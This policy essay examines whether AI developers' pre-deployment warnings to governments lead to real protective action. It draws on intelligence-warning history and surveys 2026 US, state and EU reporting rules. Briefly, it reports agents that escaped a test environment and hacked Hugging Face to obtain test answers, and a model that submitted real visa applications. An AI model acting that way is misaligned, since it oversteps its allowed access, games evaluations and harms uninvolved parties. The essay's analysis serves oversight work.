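# Turning AI developers' warnings to governments into preparedness

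## Awareness, preparedness and the gap between them

A pre-deployment notification is a report that an AI developer makes to a government about a model's capabilities or risks before releasing it. Developers of the most advanced systems increasingly send such reports when their tests show that a model could help someone do serious damage, for instance by finding flaws in widely used software. The 2026 warning about Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, was one such case. Because the developer learns of the danger first, these reports are meant to give governments time to protect people before release. Scholars of war, intelligence and disaster have studied for decades whether governments use such warning time, mostly without AI in mind, and have collected many cases in which the right people heard the news in time and little changed.

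A *warning* is a message that a specific harm may come, addressed to someone who could reduce it. A recipient has *awareness* when they know of the danger but nothing has changed that would reduce the harm. *Preparedness* means that people have taken protective steps that others can check. For example, engineers have patched the systems, a hospital has trained its staff, or a ministry has bought supplies or delegated the authority to act.

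Suppose a developer tells a national cyber agency in March that its next model, due for release in May, can break into a common brand of hospital records software. The agency's director reads the notice, believes it and briefs the minister. In May the hospitals still run the old version and are as exposed as they were in March, even though the director was aware of the danger. The software's maker has not written a patch, and nobody at the agency can order a hospital to install one.

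Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, found surprisingly little agreement among American intelligence agencies on what "warning" means. The Defense Department's warning network treats it as a distinct communication to a decision-maker that should arrive early enough for that person to avoid or reduce the harm. The political scientist Christoph Meyer and his co-authors define it by its purpose of raising awareness of an impending threat to something people value. Neither definition requires the recipient to act. That is reasonable for an intelligence service, which does not run the services that must prepare, such as hospitals, but it means that a message can fully satisfy either definition without protecting anyone.

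### Two ways for a warning to fail

Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, of the Norwegian Intelligence School, describe warning as a "joint venture" between intelligence services, which detect a threat and alert decision-makers, and the decision-makers, who respond. They sort failed warnings by which side failed. In a Type A failure the service fails to detect or communicate the threat, and in a Type B failure decision-makers receive the warning but do not act on it. Proctor (2025) summarizes the scheme in a review of their edited book, *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

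An essay by Grønning and Stenslie for the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence (KCSI) in London contains a case of each type. Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel's services had collected evidence of the preparations, including practice assaults on replicas of Israeli military sites, and foreign partners had told Israel to expect "something big". By one account, senior intelligence officers disregarded the reports because they assumed that Hamas would avoid provoking a counterattack. Days after the attack, the head of military intelligence conceded that his service had failed to warn. This looks like Type A, even though the services had the evidence.

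The American response to COVID-19 looks like Type B. Grønning and Stenslie write that US leaders mistrusted their intelligence services and ignored reports that a deadly respiratory virus was spreading in China and beyond. *The Trump Administration and the COVID-19 crisis* (2022) describes the federal response as slow and mismanaged "despite ample warning", and considers psychological, organisational and political explanations for the delay.

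The division is useful for assigning responsibility but rather coarse for other purposes. Proctor complains that some chapters of the book never state which type of failure they describe, and that some cases are open to debate. Part of the problem is that Type B groups together failures that have little in common. A minister might disbelieve the warning, believe it but have no legal power to act, or never see it because it went to the wrong department. Better evidence might help in the first case, but the second requires legislation and the third requires a more accurate list of contacts.

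### From better intelligence to better response

The study of warning grew out of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and much of the early work concerned how analysts could separate true signals from noise. In 1980 the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that it was harder to get leaders to respond to the indicators they already had, yet scholars kept asking how to improve intelligence collection. Most major wars since 1939 had begun with surprise attacks, and in most of them the victims had substantial evidence beforehand. *Surprise Attack*, Betts's later book on mid-century cases, argues that such attacks occur because political leaders disbelieve warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them.

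James Wirtz of the US Naval Postgraduate School, writing for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum, reports that scholars generally agree that accurate information, and sometimes a formal warning, exists somewhere in the system before a surprise. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, analysts and law enforcement officers knew that al-Qaeda had cells in the United States and that some operation was close, but they did not act on that knowledge in time.

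George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, extended the question from surprise attack to crises that build slowly, where outside governments might still prevent the violence. They treated it as widely accepted that preventive action needs early warning. Later writers trace to them the phrase *warning–response gap*, which means a recipient's failure to act on a warning received in time.

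*Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (Meyer, Otto and colleagues, 2010) proposed treating the gap as a problem of persuasion, when the usual explanation for some years had been that politicians lacked the will. In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) ask why officials accept some warnings from some sources and ignore or disbelieve others. They argue that would-be warners can learn the right lessons only once that question is answered. Commentators often claim that there were plenty of good warnings of the 1994 Rwandan genocide, one of the cases behind the project. In King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), Meyer doubts this, suggesting that writers may exaggerate the quality of such warnings and underrate how hard it is for decision-makers to know whom to believe. His team found that persuasiveness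 depends on the kind of conflict, the political context and the relationship between source and recipient, so part of the burden of persuading officials falls on the warner.

Meyer's group also distinguishes warnings by government insiders, such as diplomats and analysts, from warnings by outsiders, such as charities and journalists. An AI developer is an unusual outsider because it usually knows far more about the hazard than the officials it warns.

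Persuasion alone, however, is not always enough. *Warning Without Response*, an article by Monnier, Benett and colleagues on preventing armed conflict, points out that the gap is sometimes purely logistical, because nobody has the capacity to respond quickly even when the data show that violence is near. It also blames unclear triggers for response, ambiguous mandates and institutions that work in isolation from one another. In the example above, the director of the cyber agency was already fully persuaded, so a more eloquent warning from the developer would not have got any hospital's systems patched.

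### Whether the warner must convince

If a warning is an attempt at persuasion, failing to persuade the recipient counts against the warner. Henry Kissinger, the former US national security adviser, reputedly took this view, saying, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." Most writers on the subject agree with him, as Proctor shows in the 2024 monograph. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote the main American handbook of warning during the Cold War, held that a warning is useless unless it leads to action to prevent disaster. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, who wrote a more recent history, include "convincing" the decision-maker in their definition of strategic warning.

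Western intelligence services are meant to stay out of politics and not recommend policy, but an analyst whose success depends on action ends up arguing for action. Grønning and Stenslie accept that warning needs some response from the decision-maker, but they imply that the duty to persuade has limits, and they count a conscious, informed decision to take no countermeasures as sufficient. Under the Defense Department's warning handbook, a warning also succeeds if it enables a decision, including a decision not to act. There can be good reasons not to act. Protective measures cost money and can even bring on the harm they are meant to prevent, as Israeli leaders feared mobilising might do before the Yom Kippur War of 1973.

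Erik Dahl, who studied the warnings about COVID-19, worries that this sets the standard too low, and wants analysts to push harder when they feel nobody is listening. Proctor notes that it is still unclear when the standard is too high.

A sensible standard for AI developers would require more than informing officials but less than campaigning to persuade them. The developer gives the recipient enough information to make a decision, then finds out what the recipient decided. A duty only to inform could be met with an email to a general inbox. A company that argues hard that its own product is dangerously powerful is also advertising it, intentionally or not, so officials have reason to discount its arguments. Under this standard, refusing to act is a proper response if the person refusing had the authority, understood the warning and can state the reason. A refusal also leaves a record, which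 matters to Meyer, who wants the public to be able to hold officials to account when they reject warnings from trustworthy sources. But even a deliberate refusal leaves the hospitals unprepared and exposed.

### The steps from finding to readback

Betts argued in 1980 that surprise is a matter of degree, and *Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues the same about warning. It grades warnings from complete failure to full success on three dimensions: how accurately and promptly analysts understood the threat, how well the warning was communicated to people able to act, and how receptive those people were. A warning can score well on one dimension and poorly on another. In early 2022 American intelligence agencies described Russia's coming invasion of Ukraine in great detail and the Biden administration accepted their warning, but the French and German governments remained unconvinced, partly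 because they remembered the false intelligence about Iraq. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave overland.

*Heed the warning* (Ikani, 2026), a paper for the NATO Defense College, applies a similar framework to the fall of Kabul in 2021, the invasion of Ukraine and the 2023 coup in Niger. Parts of the warning chain worked well in all three cases, but the decisive shortfall was that NATO's members could not turn their differing national views into an operational consensus.

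Even this finer scale stops early for present purposes. Full success, for Ikani, culminates in decision-makers considering appropriate action. The cyber agency would score rather well on that. Measuring protection requires a longer chain, and for a developer's warning it has seven steps:

1. *Finding.* The developer's testers establish that the model can break into the records software.
2. *Message.* The developer puts the finding into a form that outsiders can use, including what it wants them to do.
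3. *Judgement.* The officials who receive the message decide whether the evidence justifies the cost of acting. It may prove a *false alarm*, a warning of a harm that does not then occur.
4. *Delivery.* The warning reaches those who can reduce the harm, here the software's maker and the hospitals, who are seldom the people the developer first wrote to.
5. *Plan and means.* Those people have a plan, and the authority, staff and money to carry it out. The plan may include a *trigger*, a condition agreed in advance which, once met, starts the action without a new decision.
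6. *Action.* An *action owner*, the named office or person with the authority and means for a given step, completes it. The maker issues a patch and each hospital installs it.
7. *Readback.* The recipients reply with what they understood and what they have done, and the sender checks the reply, much as an air traffic controller listens to a pilot repeat an instruction.

A failure at the finding or the message is Type A. Type B covers failures at any later step, which is one reason that calling a failure Type B explains so little by itself.

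Each step depends on the one before it, but people need not begin them in that order, and some must begin before there is any finding. Wirtz urges intelligence services and officials to agree before a crisis on who will receive a warning, who will recognise it as one and who will act on it. Otherwise everyone assumes that someone else is dealing with it, as officials in Washington and Hawaii did before Pearl Harbor. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* says that without a named owner, a warning is "a briefing, not a decision input".

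Each step also uses up *lead time*, the time between the warning's arrival and the point when the harm becomes possible. Ikani draws on earlier work by Wirtz for the idea that warnings have diminishing returns. Past some critical point, even an accurate warning that reaches the right people loses value, because defences take time to mobilise. If the cyber agency spends seven weeks of an eight-week notice judging the warning, the hospitals have one week left to prepare.

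### Forecasts, findings and incident reports

Developers' warnings come in three kinds, which call for different responses from the recipient. A *forecast* concerns models that do not exist yet. For example, a developer might warn that within a year or so, systems will be able to find serious flaws faster than software makers can fix them. A *finding about a finished model* gives test results for a particular system, often with a planned release date. An *incident report* describes something that has already gone wrong, such as a user committing a crime with a model or a model getting out of its test environment. It serves as a warning because the same thing may happen again. Incidents can occur during internal testing, so these reports may also come before release.

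Intelligence scholars similarly distinguish strategic warning, which is broad, long-range and often hard to act on, from tactical warning, which is specific about time and target. Dahl's research stresses that detailed, tactical warnings are what prevent attacks, even though leaders keep asking for more strategic ones. In the 2025 review, Proctor finds nothing in the sixteen cases in Grønning and Stenslie's book that contradicts Dahl, but in one of them a broad warning led to action. Norway's government had received strategic warning that Russia was seeking sensitive technology by buying companies, and lawmakers responded with broad powers to intervene in activities that threatened national security. KCSI recounts that less than three years later, in March 2021, the government used those powers to stop the sale of Bergen Engines, whose engines Norwegian services judged to be of great military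 value to Moscow.

The same division of labour suits AI. A forecast can give a legislature time to create an authority or a budget, but a hospital can't use it to decide which program to patch, so it would be a mistake to judge a forecast by whether anyone patched anything. A finding about a finished model is specific enough for that authority to act on, but usually arrives too late for a legislature to create one. An incident report may leave no time before the next incident, so the response to it depends most on arrangements already in place.

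### How AI differs from storms and attacks

Most of what scholars know about warning comes from natural disasters and enemy action. Some of it will not carry over to AI, because AI developers make the hazard they warn about, while weather forecasters and intelligence officers do not. A developer can therefore study the hazard closely before the public is exposed to it. It can also delay the hazard, which a weather service cannot do with a hurricane. If hospitals need six more weeks to prepare, the company can hold the model back for that long, though a rival may release something similar in the meantime or a thief may take the model.

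The developer also profits from the release. Delay costs it money, so it has a reason to understate a danger. But it has a reason to exaggerate the danger too, because a reputation for building powerful models attracts customers and investors. An official reading a developer's notice has to allow for both motives, which hurricane forecasters seldom have.

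## What developers now report to governments

If the developer whose model can break into hospital records software is American, in December 2026 it could report this finding to several federal offices, but no federal statute requires it to. State and European Union laws do require reports, but mostly about incidents that have already happened rather than what a model can do. The officials who receive reports have even fewer duties than developers, and none would be required to protect hospitals even if the developer used every channel available to it.

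### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, after the warning about Claude Mythos. Section 3 covers models before their release, and Section 2 covers the computer systems that attackers might target with such models.

Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*, meaning one that the government judges to have advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models reach that level, after consulting the director of CISA and other officials. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the order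 would not apply to a model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking.

Section 3(b) directed the same agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under 3(b)(i), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. The developer may have to ask, because agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

Under 3(b)(ii) the developer can give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers four days is still within the order's terms. The period counts back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. If the developer gave its model to selected companies in March and to everyone in May, officials could have had it in February. An earlier draft reportedly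 allowed 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law firm's commentary. The White House pulled that draft on 21 May, after the president reportedly worried that it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese ones. Whether 30 days is enough depends on how fast defenders can patch.

This clause gives the government access to a model but no warning about what it can do. Officials still have to discover for themselves that the model can break into the records software, unless the developer chooses to tell them.

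Under 3(b)(iii), the government and the developer together choose which trusted partners get early access, to strengthen critical infrastructure. This is probably the part of Section 3 most likely to protect anyone. With early access, the maker of the hospital software could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own product. But the order contains no criteria for choosing partners, and a partner that finds a flaw has no duty to fix it.

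Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Congress could still pass a licensing law, but officials who find a submitted model alarming cannot use Section 3 to block its release. The order also sets no penalty for developers that stay out of the framework. Arnold & Porter thinks this leaves agencies room to develop incentives for joining, and that voluntary standards may later become conditions for government contracts.

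The firm requirements are in Section 2, and they apply to agencies. Within 30 days the Department of War and the committee responsible for national security systems had to give priority to defending their networks. CISA had to issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and other guidance as appropriate. It also had to make it easier for organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. None of these duties depends on a developer's report. If the NSA decides that a new model is covered, no clause requires CISA to issue a new directive or contact hospitals.

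### The framework finished in August

The White House announced in early August that it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline, but would not reveal its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with a group of leading companies, which agreed to it.

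Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people familiar with that meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters (the "weights") private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. One source said that the framework doesn't clearly define either term. Officials asked for versions as close to launch-ready as possible. They would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment for up to 30 days, log access to it in detail, and limit access by the developer's own employees.

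Asking for launch-ready versions makes sense for testing, since an early version may behave differently from the product. But by the time the government sees a model, the developer may have been using it internally for months. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident in July in which agents built on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test they were taking. A review that waits for launch-ready models would have come too late for this incident.

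Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. Nolan points out that this excludes the Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. A voluntary American scheme probably couldn't have covered those anyway, but the exclusion also leaves out American open-weight developers, some of whom are unsure whether they could submit a model.

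Various administration officials run the review, rather than a single agency, so it is unclear which of them would be responsible for acting if they found something alarming. There may be reasons for secrecy, but the government has not published the framework, so a hospital has no way to find out what officials would do with a bad result.

### Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. It is meant to prevent organisations from duplicating scans, check that reported flaws are real, decide which matter most, and coordinate how they are fixed and how patches are distributed. The White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle in mid-July and said it had already begun to take in and prioritise flaws from across industries. The announcement contained no figures for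 flaws received or patched.

Gold Eagle is the federal channel closest to preparedness because it covers specific flaws that someone can fix, while the August framework covers a model's general abilities. An engineer can do little with a notice that a model "can break into hospital software", but a description of the faulty code gives them most of what they need. However, the clearinghouse cannot make companies fix the flaws. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as primarily a coordination mechanism, not a directive. At launch, the administration had not named the agency that would run Gold Eagle day to day, or explained how the initiative would protect the sensitive data it collected or fit with CISA's existing programmes.

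Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but expected the clearinghouse to give some help in deciding what to patch first. That help could be valuable when AI finds flaws faster than anyone can fix them. It is unclear whether companies will report their flaws. In Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warns that a bank that does so could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Arnold & Porter had raised a similar question in June, because it was unclear what protections would apply if the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired as scheduled on 30 September 2026, just as the clearinghouse was getting started.

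### CAISI and a company's own pledge

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. In August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. These agreements are voluntary and are meant to let government scientists test a model and give the developer feedback. This can make the model safer, but it does not by itself warn the people whose software the model can attack.

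The order did not name CAISI for any role. The Commerce Department is among those consulted on the benchmark, but the NSA makes the decision. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the administration had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Informal reporting might get an alarming test result to powerful people sooner, but it may also leave no record of who knew what.

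Anthropic has also made its own pledge to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs stronger protections than the company's ASL-2 safety standard, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a survey of company practices as of November 2025. Such a notice would be a warning about a finding, which the executive order does not provide for. But the quoted sentence lets Anthropic choose which office to tell, how soon and in how much detail, and the office it chooses has made no commitment in return.

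### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, the president and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's now-preferred term for artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives reports from all three and makes sure that problems are fixed. None of these layers involves reporting to the government. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

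Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later, as reported in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary. The Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

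Its first case arrived within the week. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them. The Force responded on 9 October that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this process is "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

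The statement sounds compulsory, but it does not define an incident, cite a statute or name an office to receive reports. Curi and colleagues noted that it also left unclear what penalties or enforcement a company would face for staying silent. The Force called the September accord a source of obligations, yet none of the accord's four layers contains a duty to report to the government. Companies still face real pressure to report, though it depends on the decisions of a few officials. In October Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against labs that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

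A proper channel for these warnings may follow. The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael will build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The system could name who is responsible for acting on each kind of report, which no other federal channel does. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

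The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains their central term, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. The visa applications look like a clear example, since the model was told to fill in a practice form and submitted the real one when the practice form failed to load.

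The practices also cover near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one. They provide channels for sharing both incidents and near-misses with the three agencies. Near-misses are particularly useful as warnings because they occur before the harm does. The practices call for tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and stronger controls before the system resumes work. They are voluntary, so they don't require developers to report or the agencies to respond.

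In November the Force softened its approach. *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 金融界, cites an unnamed official who said that Force officials at a White House meeting on 12 November urged agencies to limit regulatory penalties for at least a year so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a think tank's newsletter, says the relief is meant for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks that report "voluntarily" and in good faith, which is hard to reconcile with "not optional". Both accounts describe a non-binding recommendation to regulators.

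### California, New York and Illinois

State laws impose reporting duties, with penalties for violations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

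New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed with the governor brought it close to California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and the reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena found that all three laws define "critical safety incident" identically, so that definition largely determines what American states will learn from developers.

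It has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

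Arnold and Llerena apply this category to the Hugging Face breach and find each of its conditions open to doubt. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have just been using every available means to solve the task, and public reports do not show whether they tried to hide what they did. The condition about the test's purpose is arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, because the breach injured nobody and cost little. The developer may therefore have had no duty to tell any of the three states that a model had escaped, found a previously unknown flaw and hacked an uninvolved company. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether an event meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, and that the point of a report is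 to start that investigation. Their objection seems right. They propose that developers report any unexpected event that shows dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, with correspondingly lighter paperwork.

The 15-day rule would not apply to the hospital finding, because a test result is not an incident. SB 53 does require large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. It also requires them to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. If the hospital finding counted as a catastrophic risk at all, the public could first learn of it on the day the model came out.

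Arnold and Llerena write that existing laws require incident reports to include little more than the date and a short summary, which would not be enough for a software maker to patch anything. California's emergency office must review the incident reports it receives and, from 2027, publish an anonymised summary each year. It may pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Some state laws restrict what officials can share from companies' assessments of internal use. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing because those assessments are among the most likely sources of information that matters to national security.

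### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American companies. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of these. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission may receive this notice long before the model's release, but the notice is about the size of the training run, and the developer may not yet know what the model can do. Under Article 55, the developer must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

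A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signatories promise to send the AI Office a report on each such model's risks, and the measures taken against them, by the time they put the model on the market. The code also sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The model report is the nearest European equivalent of a warning about a finding, but a developer can deliver it on release day, which leaves no lead time.

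The Commission has stronger powers than any American recipient. It can demand information, test the model itself and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. But it has no duty to use these powers, and they apply to the model, not the hospitals. Arnold and Llerena add that Article 78(5) would let the Commission share what it learns with countries such as the United States, once the two sides have agreed on confidentiality. American officials might then receive a report on an American model through the Commission, even though the developer had no legal duty to give them that report.

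### Bills before Congress

Congress has not passed any frontier AI bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to Hashim's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, the bill would make all frontier developers publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, and would make the larger ones follow a published safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. Trahan has since revised it. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the revised bill and two rivals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Blocking a release would give more time to patch software, but someone would still have to do the patching.

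### The channels in December 2026

| Channel | Who reports what | When | To whom | Compulsory? | Duty on the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and August framework | Developers give access to covered closed models | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | NSA, CISA, Treasury and other officials | No | None to act on what the review finds |
| Gold Eagle | Companies and open-source projects send software flaws | As they find them | Treasury-led clearinghouse | No | To coordinate and prioritise fixes; nobody has to patch |
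| CAISI agreements | Developers that have signed give access to major models | Before and after release | CAISI (now CAISSI) | No | None to warn or protect others |
| Anthropic's pledge (as of 2025) | Anthropic reports that a model needs protections above ASL-2 | No deadline in the pledge | "A relevant U.S. Government entity" | No | None |
| White House accord | Company teams and auditors report on controls | During training and deployment | The company's own board committee | No | Board ensures that problems are fixed; none on government |
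| Super Intelligence Force statement | All AI companies report incidents involving their models | "Immediately" | No office named; reporting system still to come | Officials say so, but state no penalty | None |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Developers report control incidents and near-misses | During training and testing | The three agencies | No | None |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents; large ones also summarise internal-use risks | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; summaries normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in emergencies | Yes | To review incident reports and publish a yearly summary from 2027; none to take protective steps |
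| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers report critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes | None to take protective steps |
| EU AI Act | Developers of systemic-risk models report the training threshold and serious incidents | Two weeks for the threshold; "without undue delay" for incidents | European Commission and its AI Office | Yes | None to take protective steps, though the Commission may restrict a model |
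| EU code of practice | Signatories send a risk report on each systemic-risk model | By the time the model goes on the market | AI Office | No, but a way to show compliance with the Act | None to take protective steps |

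## What the message asks the recipient to do

The reporting rules of 2026 mostly cover when and to whom a developer reports, and leave open what the developer should ask the recipient to do. American commanders in Hawaii received a warning of war ten days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and much of what went wrong afterwards can be traced to the warning's instructions and the commanders' replies.

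### The war warning of 27 November

Two officers shared the defence of Hawaii. Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet, and Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the Army forces, whose main job was to protect the fleet in harbour. On 26 November the United States gave Japan a diplomatic reply that the War and Navy Departments were sure Japan would reject. The next day both departments warned their commanders around the Pacific.

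The Navy's message, which survives as the Chief of Naval Operations' *Exhibit No. 8 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), began "This despatch is to be considered a war warning". The Chief wrote that Japan would probably attack within days and that the likely targets were the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula, or possibly Borneo, but he did not list Hawaii. Kimmel's instructions were to "execute an appropriate defensive deployment" in preparation for his tasks under the war plan.

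It is still unclear what the message meant by a deployment, according to *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (Dorn, 1995), a Pentagon review of how the government had treated the two men. It could have meant taking the fleet to sea. Kimmel took it to mean continuing the patrols he had been running for weeks. He kept his ships in port, with their bows towards the entrance so that they could leave quickly, and nobody in the Navy Department objected.

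Short's message was worse. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, was away on manoeuvres, so several officials drafted it in his name. *Critical Period*, part of the Army's 1944 inquiry report, goes through the text clause by clause. The message told Short that "hostile action" was "possible at any moment" and that he should undertake "such reconnaissance and other measures as you deem necessary". But he was not to alarm civilians or reveal his intentions, he could tell only the "minimum essential officers", and Washington wanted Japan to commit the first overt act. The inquiry thought that the number of authors might explain the message's "confusing and conflicting tenor".

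The only specific measure in the message was reconnaissance, which Short thought was a mistake because the Navy had taken over long-range patrols. He did not query the order or ask Kimmel whether the Navy was flying the patrols. Within an hour he had chosen the lowest of his three alert levels, which covered sabotage. His men parked the Army's planes close together to make them easier to guard, but this also left them more vulnerable to bombing.

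### Short's reply

The message also included the request "Report measures taken," which a modern designer of warnings would approve of. Short answered, "Report Department alerted to prevent sabotage. Liaison with Navy." This readback showed that he had prepared for the wrong danger.

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and General Leonard Gerow, the head of the War Plans Division, both initialled the reply. It also bore the stamp of Marshall, the chief of staff, though he could not remember seeing it and noticed at the inquiry that someone had filed it behind a reply from General Douglas MacArthur in the Philippines. Nobody wrote back to Short. He testified that when he heard no comment he was "a hundred percent convinced that they agreed with it", since they had far more information than he did. Asking for a reply and then not checking it was arguably worse than never asking, because Short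 took the silence as approval.

The sources disagree about why Short focused on sabotage. *The War Reaches America*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, puts much of the blame on a second telegram, from Army intelligence, which arrived at about the same time and told Hawaii to expect subversive activities. *Critical Period* finds that Short had made his choice before that telegram came, and notes that it also mentioned hostilities. If that order of events is right, the second telegram only reinforced his mistake. On 28 November Washington sent another message about sabotage. Short replied with a long account of his precautions against it, and the War Department again failed to notice his mistake.

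The wording was not solely to blame, however, because a good recipient can make up for a poor message. Washington sent similar messages to the Philippines, Panama and the American West Coast, and *Critical Period* records that all three commanders reported stronger measures than Short, who was responsible for protecting the fleet. The general in San Francisco had already put his harbour on alert after a vaguer warning three days earlier.

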